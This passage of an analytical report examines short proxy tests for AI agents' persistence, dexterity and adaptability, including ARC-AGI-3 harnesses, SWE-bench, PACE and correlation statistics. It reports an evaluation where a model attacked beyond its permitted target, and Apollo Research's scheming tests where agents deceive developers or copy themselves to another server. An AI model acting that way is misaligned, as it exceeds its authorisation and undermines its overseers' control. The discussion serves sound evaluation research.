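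This brings reasoning back into the test, since working out that a task is impossible can be harder than doing a possible one. The designer also has to know which tasks are impossible. A dictionary can show that an anagram has no solution, but nobody can prove that a fact is nowhere on the web. A closed collection like BrowseComp-Plus would make this easier, because a designer could delete the documents that support an answer. Chen and colleagues did something similar there by accident when they showed agents only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, this cut the answer out of every document that was supposed to contain it. On those questions, an agent gained little by searching longer and got no credit for stopping.

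After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and measures how often they go beyond the target they have permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Such overreach is a risk with an agent that persists too long. But an agent that gave up after its first command would also stay within its permitted target, so the result can't show whether Astra worked for the right length of time.

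### Dexterity

The natural way to test dexterity is to give the agent one small action and check whether it does it correctly. ScreenSpot-Pro does this for computer control. The model has to find and click the right point in a crowded interface, according to the software company Vellum. OpenAI reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A single click leaves almost no room for planning or giving up, but errors can still easily come from perception. A model that clicks beside the right icon may have found the icon and given slightly wrong coordinates, or it may have mistaken one grey square for another. An experimenter can test a person's eyes and hand separately, but when a model looks at a screenshot and writes two numbers, it isn't clear where seeing ends and pointing begins. A simple control would be to give the model a written list of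 every button and its position. If the errors disappeared, the problem was in reading the screen.

On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole computer tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If a task needed ten clicks as hard as those in ScreenSpot-Pro and one miss ended the run, Astra would finish 47% of tasks and Sol 7%. The actual gap is only seven points, although OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit, so the comparison isn't strict. Everyday clicks are probably easier than ScreenSpot-Pro's. Pointing tests also score only the first try, whereas on most computer tasks an agent can click again after a miss, which may be where some of Sol's extra 35 minutes went.

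Replacing the screen with text removes most of the perception problem. In one of the block tests by Everitt and colleagues, the agent receives a description of the towers to build, so it doesn't have to design them, and issues commands such as picking up a block or stacking it on another. The score is the number of blocks that would have to move between towers to turn the agent's result into the requested one, so zero is perfect. The agent still has to do some planning, because it can't move a block at the bottom of a tower until it has moved those above it. In the larger task that this test supports, the program also replaces one action in five with a random one. That makes the task more realistic, but the agent then has to notice and repair the errors, so the result no longer reflects dexterity alone.

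A test with no planning or perception would be something like copying out a command with the correct punctuation. Nearly all strong models would pass, so the score would isolate one skill but would not distinguish between those models.

### Adaptability and the hidden toy

Developmental psychologists have a test of whether a baby can stop doing what worked before. An experimenter hides a toy under box A while the baby watches, and the baby reaches for it and finds it. After repeating this several times, the experimenter hides the toy under box B, again while the baby watches. Babies of about eight to twelve months often still reach for box A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error and usually attribute it to weak inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. Most children stop making the error around their first birthday.

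Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, turned the game into a written quiz for language models. They took multiple-choice questions in arithmetic, common sense, cause and effect, and science, and cut each to two options. The model saw 3 to 25 solved examples, followed by a new question. In the A-not-B condition, the answer to every example was A and the answer to the new question was B. In the control condition, the examples didn't follow this pattern. The score was the change in accuracy between the two conditions, over 100 questions of each type.

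The paper's headline figure is an 83.3% drop in arithmetic accuracy for Llama 3 8B, a small model. After 25 examples, its accuracy fell from 36% to 6%, or 30 percentage points. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model was already behaving strangely before the misleading pattern was introduced. After 25 examples, accuracy fell by an average of 8.7% for the two large models and 20.8% for the two small ones, relative to their starting accuracy. The pattern made little difference on science questions, which all four models answered almost perfectly.

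That last result suggests that the test may instead measure how well a model knows the subject, since a model has little use for the pattern unless it can't do the arithmetic. One of the small models, Qwen1.5 7B, even improved when all the examples had the answer A, apparently because it preferred one letter to the other. When Han and colleagues changed only the letters, to E and F, its accuracy fell by 41% after 25 examples. Their comparison with people involved four mathematics students, which is too few to show much.

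The quiz also differs from the game in that the baby sees the toy move, while the model gets no signal that the situation has changed. After 25 answers of A in a row, guessing A again is defensible. The working definition treats adaptability as a response to feedback, which this quiz doesn't give. The quiz is now mainly of historical value, since the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

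A better test would let the agent act, see what happens and adjust. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a benchmark introduced in March 2026, does this with small turn-based games. The agent gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to press buttons, work out what they do, guess how to win, and revise its guesses when a new level introduces something unexpected. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge beyond very basic notions about the physical world, and human testers could solve all of them.

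Scoring depends on the number of actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs twice as many actions as this player on a level gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. The penalty for extra actions is meant to discourage brute force, so a persistent agent could solve every level by trying one thing after another and still get a very low score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games by this measure.

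When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model reached 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning available from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

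The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons. A comparison at equal settings is fairer:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap between the two harnesses is 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort. More reasoning helps a great deal on the Standard harness but makes no visible difference on the other, though a score of 98% leaves little room to improve. Perhaps the model uses the extra reasoning on the Standard harness to rework what it had already worked out a move earlier.

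OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, describes how the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and, once the record passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest moves as well. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. The lower score came partly from making Sol continue each game without its earlier reasoning, so it understated how well the model could play.

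The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, since the model was the same in both runs (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness for the score itself, but Sol had the same two settings in July and reached only 38.3%. The sets of games differed, so the difference between Sol's and Astra's scores is not an exact measure. But 60 points is too large a difference to attribute to the choice of games, and most of it must come from the model.

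Other harnesses make it harder to tell how much of a score is due to the model. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that Nvidia reached 100% with the same model plus memory and tools. If these results hold up, the right software can make Opus 5 look as adaptable as Astra, but it matters what that software contains. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't, so the designers had evidently done the adapting.

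According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but admits that different settings for different companies make comparisons less equal.

This is a sensible line, but it doesn't settle which of Astra's scores measures its adaptability. An agent can't revise a belief that the harness has deleted, so the Standard score partly measures how well the model leaves notes for itself. The Provider Adapter score measures the model and memory together. The better harness for forecasting long tasks is the one the agent will use on them. To say anything about the model alone, evaluators would have to run several models on several harnesses and see whether the ranking of the models stays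 the same.

Even then, the ranking would reflect more than adaptability. ARC Prize lists four abilities the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Course correction appears only as part of the last. A model that guesses the rules correctly at first sight will get an excellent score without ever having to revise its guess.

### Tasks made by rule

The Duke result is an extreme case of a familiar problem. Once a test is public, developers can tune a harness to it, and its answers can end up in a model's training data. A browsing agent might also find them during the test. ARC Prize deals with this by keeping some games private. The alternative is procedural generation, in which a program makes new instances of a task by rule. In the block tests, the program draws the heights at random, so there is no answer to memorise, and the designer can produce as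 many instances as needed for the statistics. Brown and colleagues also used procedural generation for their proxy tests.

Generating instances also lets the designer change one feature at a time, such as making the tower fall at eight blocks instead of twelve, and include instances known to be impossible. Every rerun gets a new instance, so a model can't succeed by repeating an old solution.

Generating test instances with a program doesn't protect against a model that learns the rule, because a developer who has the program can train on a million instances. A model that had practised on generated A-not-B quizzes would soon learn that the last question breaks the pattern, and it would score perfectly without becoming any more adaptable elsewhere. The number of instances can also mislead. A thousand towers with different block heights are in some ways one task repeated, and results on them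 reveal little about how an agent would persist at anything else.

The larger drawback of generated tests is that they are less realistic, because a program can generate only the difficulties its author thought of. In the billing job from earlier, the log might not match the documentation, and the person who knows why might be on holiday, but nobody writes a rule for that. Games have the same limitation. Business Standard reports that ARC Prize itself cautioned against treating Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, partly because ARC Prize's environments are closed and rule-bound. BrowseComp-Plus is a compromise that uses a fixed collection of real web pages. Checking it took 14 student annotators and more than 400 hours, and eliminated a third of the original questions. A generator would have produced 830 questions in seconds, but their quality would have been lower.

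### Tests borrowed from people

Several of these tests began as tests for humans, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that researchers borrow them too easily. She argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, that a test can be valid for people and still rest on assumptions that fail for machines. Psychologists call a test construct-valid if it measures the general ability it is meant to. A person who does well on a reasoning test has probably reasoned, but a language model may instead have seen something similar in training or found a shortcut that no person would notice.

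In her own research, for example, her group gave AI models and people simple visual puzzles and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When their answers were right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, and the models only about 70%. For the models' other correct answers, the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples by relying on something the designer hadn't intended, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

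The progressive-ratio task shows how the problem affects persistence. The test works on people because pressing a key 640 times is boring and tiring, so those who carry on must want the reward or have some self-discipline. A model doesn't get physically tired, and it may carry on because of its training or prompt, or because it is stuck in a loop, so its number of presses doesn't measure the same thing as a person's.

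A test can help forecast an agent's performance even if it is unclear which skill the test measures. If the number of times an agent measures a block predicts whether it will finish a software repair, an evaluator can use that count in forecasts. That doesn't make the test useful for diagnosing what is wrong with an agent. Forecasters should also be a little cautious, because a correlation that nobody understands may vanish with the next generation of models.

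Another reply is that human tests have the same weakness. Mitchell herself describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill while one puppet helped it and another pushed it down. The babies reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the scenes with the helper, and found that babies chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first study's lead author then found faults in the new experiment, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks researchers who test AI should work in the same way, looking for other explanations of a good score, running control experiments to rule them out, and varying the test in ways that shouldn't matter.

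Some tests already include such controls. Changing the letters from A and B to E and F, for example, revealed a bias that the main experiment had hidden. ARC Prize examined how Astra solved the ARC-AGI-3 games and found that it wrote down their mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented. That is some evidence that Astra didn't just find a lucky shortcut. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, usually a critic of language models, found it impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

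## Short tests used to predict scores on longer tasks

Brown and colleagues examined whether short tests can predict results on a longer task by comparing AI agents' scores on their generated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability with the agents' scores on SWE-bench. An adaptability test that uses an idea from developmental psychology had a correlation of r = 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test of only about ten steps correlated strongly with many of the other evaluations, which take hundreds of steps.

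The coefficient r is 1 when the agents' scores on two tests lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line accounts for, which is 90% for an r of 0.95 and 64% for an r of 0.8.

Brown and colleagues then used the short tests to predict agents' SWE-bench scores. The predictions were correct but had large error bars, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They think testing more models on more synthetic tests would make such forecasts quick and inexpensive. Their abstract omits how many models and tests they used, and the weight the 0.95 deserves depends on both numbers. It also omits which skills the three runners-up targeted and which psychological experiment inspired the best test. The hidden-toy game is an obvious candidate, but there are others.

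### What a small sample does to a correlation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were eight models. The usual way to get a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a quantity z whose sampling error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of models n:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

An r of 0.95 gives a z of 1.83, and with eight models the standard error is 0.45. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from 0.96 to 2.71. Converted back into correlations, that is 0.74 to 0.99. Other sample sizes give these 95% intervals:

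| Number of models | Observed r = 0.95 | Observed r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 to 0.997 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.74 to 0.99 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 14 | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.47 to 0.93 |
| 22 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.57 to 0.91 |

With eight models, the adaptability test would almost certainly have some real relationship with SWE-bench scores. But the confidence intervals for correlations of 0.95 and 0.8 overlap too much for anyone to be confident that it was a better predictor than the next-best tests.

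The formula assumes that scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which may not be true of a handful of AI models from different generations. For example, seven strong models might have scores with a standard deviation of 3 points on each of two tests, and no correlation between the tests. Adding one old model that scores 40 points below their average on both tests raises the correlation to 0.96. That correlation comes entirely from the old model, so it doesn't help an evaluator choose between the seven strong ones, which is usually the goal.

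Picking the best of several tests raises r further, because every observed correlation is partly due to chance, and chance has probably inflated the highest one. Suppose that ten tests each have a true correlation of 0.8 with SWE-bench and are run on eight models. If their chance errors are independent, the highest observed r will average about 0.95, and several others will be above 0.8. Brown and colleagues found a very similar pattern, although in this example the test with the highest r is no better than the rest. In practice, the tests all run on the same models, so their errors would be partly shared and the inflation would be smaller.

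Selection alone is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.95, though. With eight models and twenty independent tests that have no relationship with SWE-bench, there is a 64% chance that at least one test reaches an r of 0.71 in either direction, but a less than 1% chance that one reaches 0.95. With five models, the chance that one reaches 0.95 rises to nearly one in four.

We should also expect large error bars, even when r is 0.95. Suppose the eight models' SWE-bench scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. A straight-line forecast for a new model with an average score on the short test would have a 95% interval of about ±17.5 points. For a model two standard deviations above average, the kind people most want to forecast, the interval would be about ±21.5 points. Intervals this wide make a forecast easy to get right, since a forecast of 50% would count as correct if the real score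 were anywhere between 33% and 67%.

More models would narrow these intervals but wouldn't fix the selection problem. Fixing it requires choosing the test first, then checking how well it predicts longer-task scores for models that weren't used to choose it.

### SWE-bench as a stand-in for long tasks

Even a precise forecast of SWE-bench scores is only as useful as the benchmark itself. In each task, the agent gets a real program's code and a bug report, and has to find and change the relevant code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) sums up this format as "issue in, patch out" and notes that the bugs come mainly from popular Python projects.

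Programmers hired by OpenAI in 2024 to vet the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500, estimated that about two in five would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and fewer than one in ten would take more than an hour. Those times are far below the time horizons that METR now reports for leading models. The tasks do require many dependent actions, because the agent has to search the code, edit it and run tests. But an agent that is very good at half-hour repairs may still fail at a week-long project.

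The scores themselves have become hard to trust. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found that of 138 problems models often failed, at least 59.4% (82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

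The audit came out after the workshop where Brown and colleagues presented their paper, and it makes a correlation of 0.95 harder to interpret. If 10% of the variation in SWE-bench scores came from memorised answers and faulty tests, and was unrelated to skill, a perfect test of skill would correlate with those scores at √0.9, or about 0.95. A real short test has noise of its own, so it should correlate less strongly. But contamination could raise the correlation, because newer models have probably seen more of the answers and also do better on most short tests.

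Other researchers have started to replace SWE-bench with longer tasks. *SWE-Hub* (2026) argues that having agents fix reported faults isn't enough to measure what they can do. It points to benchmarks such as SWE-EVO, in which an agent extends existing software, and NL2Repo-Bench, in which it builds a whole code repository from a written description. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), each task is a series of large requests on the same program, and the agent starts every step from the code it wrote in the previous ones. The agent has several hours for each step, and the model solutions run to tens of thousands of lines.

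Each SWE-bench task starts from somebody else's code, so an agent's bad decisions don't carry over to the next task. In Multi-step SWE, the agent builds on its own code, and by the third step it may have to work around or replace a clumsy design from the first. Persistence and the ability to repair its own mistakes should therefore matter much more. A short test that predicted Multi-step SWE scores would be far better evidence about long-horizon work than one that predicts SWE-bench scores.

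### PACE: predicting agents from exam questions

*PACE* ("Proxy for Agentic Capability Evaluation"; Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar to Brown and colleagues with a very different kind of short test. It examined whether a model's performance on ordinary benchmark questions, which it answers in a single reply without acting as an agent, could predict how well it performs as one.

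They started with 19 existing benchmarks, which gave them a pool of 44,238 questions, and sorted the abilities that these require into 11 categories:

- instruction following
- combining information from long texts
- error recovery
- planning
- code generation
- information retrieval
- searching code
- calling tools
- reasoning
- understanding images
- verification and testing

Error recovery here roughly corresponds to adaptability, and tool calling to dexterity. Persistence has no counterpart, which makes sense because a model that answers in one reply has little opportunity to give up halfway.

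Song and colleagues tried to predict the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks, with every model run in the same harness, OpenHands. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include screenshots and diagrams; SWT-Bench, in which the agent writes tests that expose a bug; and GAIA, in which it answers questions that often require browsing the web.

For each target, they choose 100 questions in two ways. They give every question i a relevance |ρᵢ|, where ρᵢ is the Spearman rank correlation between the models' scores on that question and their scores on the target. This correlation compares only the order of the models. Taking the absolute value makes a question that the better models tend to get wrong count as much as one they tend to get right. One list, called local, contains the questions with the highest relevance.

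For the other list, called global, they first look for broad patterns in the whole table of models and questions, using a technique called singular value decomposition. Each question gets a leverage hᵢ, which is large if the question contributes a lot to those patterns. They then rank the questions by hᵢ|ρᵢ|. A regression on each list predicts the target score, and the final forecast is a weighted average,

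$$\hat{y} = \lambda\,\hat{y}_{\text{local}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_{\text{global}}$$

where held-out validation determines λ.

To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression on the other 13, and predicted the score of the missing one. They compared PACE with the lasso, a standard method that chooses questions and sets their weights in a single step. "Fitted" in this table means that the method had seen the scores of all 14 models, and "held out" means that it hadn't seen the score it was predicting:

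| Target | PACE: average error, held out | PACE: rank correlation, fitted | PACE: held out | Lasso: rank correlation, fitted | Lasso: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 points | 0.85 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 points | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 points | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 points | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

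The lasso column for SWE-bench Verified shows how selection can inflate apparent accuracy. When fitted to all 14 models, the lasso reproduced their scores with an average error of 0.00 points and ranked them perfectly, but it was nearly useless for a model it hadn't seen. Selection could also have inflated Brown and colleagues' 0.95, though not nearly as much, because that figure comes from one short test rather than a hundred adjustable weights.

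With so many questions and so few models, chance matches are common. If six of the 13 models answer a question correctly, and those six are a random selection, the chance that they are exactly the six best or the six worst agents is 2 in 1,716. If every question in the pool were like this, about 50 would sort the agents perfectly by luck, enough to fill half of a 100-question test. PACE holds up much better than the lasso because it scores each question separately instead of using regression to select questions.

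PACE does worst on SWE-bench Verified, the target that Brown and colleagues also used. Its average error there is only 2.09 points, but the lasso missed by only 2.82 points even though its predictions gave almost no information about the order of the models. The 14 models must have had very similar scores, so any guess near the average would have been close. PACE picked the better of two models 78.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Its ordinary correlation with the real scores was 0.61. Song and colleagues report no error bars for these figures, but with 14 models, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.86 for the correlation.

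The result for SWE-bench Verified also depends heavily on resampling. A score on a few hundred tasks is noisy, so Song and colleagues repeatedly resampled the target tasks and fitted the regression to all the resampled scores together. Without this step, the rank correlation drops from 0.67 to 0.39.

Leaving out one model at a time is also an easier test than forecasting the next generation. The 14 models include Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex, Kimi K2 and K2.5, and MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5. Eleven of them have at least one relative from the same company in the sample, so PACE's prediction for Opus 4.6 is calibrated partly on Opus 4.5's scores. A forecaster in early 2026 would not have had scores from such close relatives of the models due in the autumn. Song and colleagues accept that errors may grow when a new model differs a lot from those used for calibration, and they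 advise updating the calibration set regularly.

SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 63 of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on it came from two visual benchmarks, VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles) and VisualWebBench (questions about web pages). Only 12 involved calling tools, seven writing code and three recovering from errors. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already handle the basics of editing code, so questions about those basics don't distinguish between them, whereas the visual questions do.

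That explanation is plausible, but it weakens another claim in the paper, that the chosen questions reveal which abilities each agent benchmark demands. Repairing a Python program doesn't require solving picture puzzles. The puzzles probably predict SWE-bench scores because models that are better at one difficult task tend to be better at others, so training a coding agent on picture puzzles would probably do little to improve its coding. Song and colleagues caution that the weights on individual questions may not be reliable.

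Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to screen candidate models and check on models during training before paying for the full benchmark. They estimate that one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or nearly $600 for all 500, while a VisualPuzzles question costs less than two cents. They warn that a developer who knows PACE's 100 questions could train a model to answer them without making it a better agent, and that they tested only one harness.

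There is another way to save money that does without a separate proxy test. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates one ability for the model, θₘ, and one for the harness, θₛ, from how other agents did on the same benchmark, and adds them to predict a new combination:

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta_m + \theta_s$$

That prediction serves as the starting guess. The evaluator then runs the new agent on the benchmark tasks that should reveal the most about its ability, and updates the guess after each one. The paper tests this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 held-out model-harness combinations, in which both the model and the harness had appeared in other agents. The method addresses the harness problem that PACE leaves open, and the evaluator still measures performance on the real task while running only part of the benchmark. It can't serve as an early warning, because it needs a benchmark of the full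 task and other agents' results on it.

### Apollo's test of its own precursors

A bad forecast would do the most harm when it is used for early warning. Developers sometimes defend a system with a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe to use. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these arguments often assume that evaluators will see precursor capabilities before a model develops the dangerous ones. The UK government's AISI also tests for precursors, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists as one category of autonomy tests and describes as "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities".

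Apollo Research, where Pistillo and Stix had argued for reporting precursors, could check this assumption because it had built tests of two supposed precursors to scheming in May 2024 and released tests of scheming itself that December. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two. The precursor tests came first, so nobody could have chosen them for matching the scheming results, which makes this a fairer test of prediction than a correlation calculated afterwards.

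The first supposed precursor was self-reasoning, a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation. In one task, the agent has to write an email containing a mild swear word, but a filter scrambles the word whenever the agent writes it. The agent has to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The other supposed precursor was theory of mind, or keeping track of what someone else knows. Here the agent orders supplies for a party where the parents will learn their baby's sex. It has to read the doctor's email to know what to buy, then delete the emails that would spoil the surprise.

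In the scheming tests, an agent receives a goal and then discovers that its developers or users want something else. The tests check whether it deceives or undermines them, for example by copying itself to another server.

Each task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differed in how many hints the agent got. In the email task, the easy version's instructions explained the filter and gave the location of the list, while the hard version gave no hints. Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each evaluation and recorded how often they succeeded.

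The researchers then looked for a pair of thresholds, one for precursor scores and one for scheming scores, that would work as an alarm. Ideally, no model would reach the scheming threshold without having passed the precursor threshold. They tried a ten-by-ten grid of thresholds at each difficulty. Some pairs had few misses, meaning models that reached the scheming threshold without setting off the alarm, but often for almost trivial reasons, such as a scheming threshold as high as 0.85. They found many misses when the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold.

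Linear predictions also did poorly. Precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores, although the easy versions predicted each other better than the medium or hard ones did. Apollo judged the precursors' predictive power to be low to medium, with the easy ones somewhat useful and the hard ones neutral or "actively misleading". Even this overstates their practical usefulness, because an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which versions would predict best.

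Apollo blames the design of the hard precursor tests, which tend to depend on a single unexpected insight, such as realizing that something is altering the agent's own output. Such tampering hardly ever happens in normal use, so even very capable models don't check for it and score zero. The added difficulty had little to do with scheming. Short tests of adaptability could easily have the same flaw.

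Apollo examined whether the precursors would give early warning of scheming by checking whether models scored higher on the precursor tests than on scheming tests of the same difficulty. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. This check is weaker than it sounds because the two kinds of test have no common scale, and making the scheming tasks harder would be enough to produce higher scores on the precursor tests. A proper check of which came first would compare dates, such as the month when a model first passed the precursor test and the month when a model first schemed.

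The most serious objection to the back-test is that its target mixes capability with propensity, as Apollo admits. A model may be able to copy itself to another server and still not do it, so no test of capability could fully predict the result. Consistent with this, a general measure of model ability had a correlation of 0.816 with precursor scores but only 0.412 with scheming scores, and the second correlation was not statistically significant.

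Propensity might also help explain why the easy versions did better. The easy prompt for the copying task tells the agent to achieve its goal at all costs and mentions the commands it could use to copy itself. The result then depends less on what the model tends to do and more on what it can do, so a capability precursor is more likely to predict it.

But unwillingness to scheme is a good explanation only for false alarms, in which a model does well on the precursors and then doesn't scheme. It can't explain misses, in which a model schemes despite a low precursor score. In those cases, either the supposed "but for" skill wasn't necessary or the test failed to detect it, and a regulator who relied on the test would have had no warning. Misses were also the errors Apollo cared about most.

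Apollo called the study a research note, with less rigorous analysis than a full paper, and asked readers not to draw broad conclusions from it. It advised measuring the dangerous capability directly wherever possible and building precursor tests only when that fails. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, had also preferred whole tasks, saying in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *34* (2024), that it is "hard to know exactly what the limiting capabilities are". A test designer who picks three skills has to assume that one of them is what holds agents back, which isn't necessary when testing a whole task.

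If evaluators test only the full task, a model may score zero until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Apollo's difficulty levels suggest that evaluators could get earlier warning, without having to guess the right precursor, by running the target task with hints and then removing them. From the easy to the medium versions of Apollo's scheming tests, scores fell in 55.3% of cases and rose in 7.9%, so hints usually helped when they made any difference. A model that can do the dangerous task only when told how is probably closer to doing it alone than a model that fails even then, but nobody will know how much closer until evaluators have tested several generations of models on the same tasks.

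## Whether the skills can be told apart from general ability

A short test of persistence could predict SWE-bench scores without measuring persistence, because better AI models score higher on nearly everything. Statisticians call a dimension shared by many tests a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If a general factor accounts for most of the variation between AI agents, persistence, dexterity and adaptability may not be distinct skills.

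### Subtracting general ability

If a short test and SWE-bench each correlate with general ability at 0.97, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94. The best of Brown and colleagues' tests correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95, so on these assumptions general ability would account for almost all of that correlation.

Partial correlation measures what is left. With x for the short test, y for the target task and g for general ability, it is

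$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation is the correlation between the parts of x and y that remain after subtracting a straight-line fit on g from each. In the example it is 0.0091/0.0591, or about 0.15. General ability already accounts for 94% of the variation in SWE-bench scores, and the short test would explain only about 2% of the rest.

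The figure of 0.97 is an assumption, and the result depends on it heavily:

| Correlation of each test with general ability | Correlation between the tests with no specific link | Partial correlation if the observed figure is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 0.975 | 0.95 | −0.01 |

An observed correlation of 0.95 is therefore compatible with either a strong link specific to the skill or no such link. A small sample adds uncertainty. With eight models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.15 runs from about −0.68 to 0.81, and distinguishing 0.15 from zero would take roughly 170 models.

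Errors in measuring general ability also bias the result. Suppose an evaluator's index of general ability has a correlation of 0.95 with actual general ability, which would be very good. In the original example, where no specific link exists, each test's correlation with the index drops to 0.92 and the partial correlation is 0.61. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the short test measures something beyond general ability, because controlling for the index does not remove all of general ability's influence.

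An evaluator can also easily overcorrect for general ability. If the index of general ability includes long agent tasks, it already reflects some of the benefit of persistence, so subtracting it removes part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure. A better index would consist of many questions that a model answers in a single reply, where giving up early is hardly possible.

### How much a single dimension explains

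Forecasters have predicted agents' scores fairly well from measures that contain no information about agent skills. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared several such measures on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. One was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, calculated without the benchmark being predicted. Another was a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' replies. The typical error was 6.8 points for the principal component and 8.0 for Elo, compared with 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date.

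They then forecast SWE-bench Verified scores in two steps, with a straight line from release date to Elo and an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark. For January 2026 they predicted 54% for models in a simple harness and 87% for models in the best harnesses. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected scores up to March 2026, mostly from developers' own reports, and the top score was about 81%, roughly six points below the higher forecast. One likely reason for the gap is that the curve allowed scores to approach 100%, which the benchmark's faulty tests make very hard to reach. The forecast is still good evidence for the general factor, because it came this close almost a year ahead using only release dates and chat ratings.

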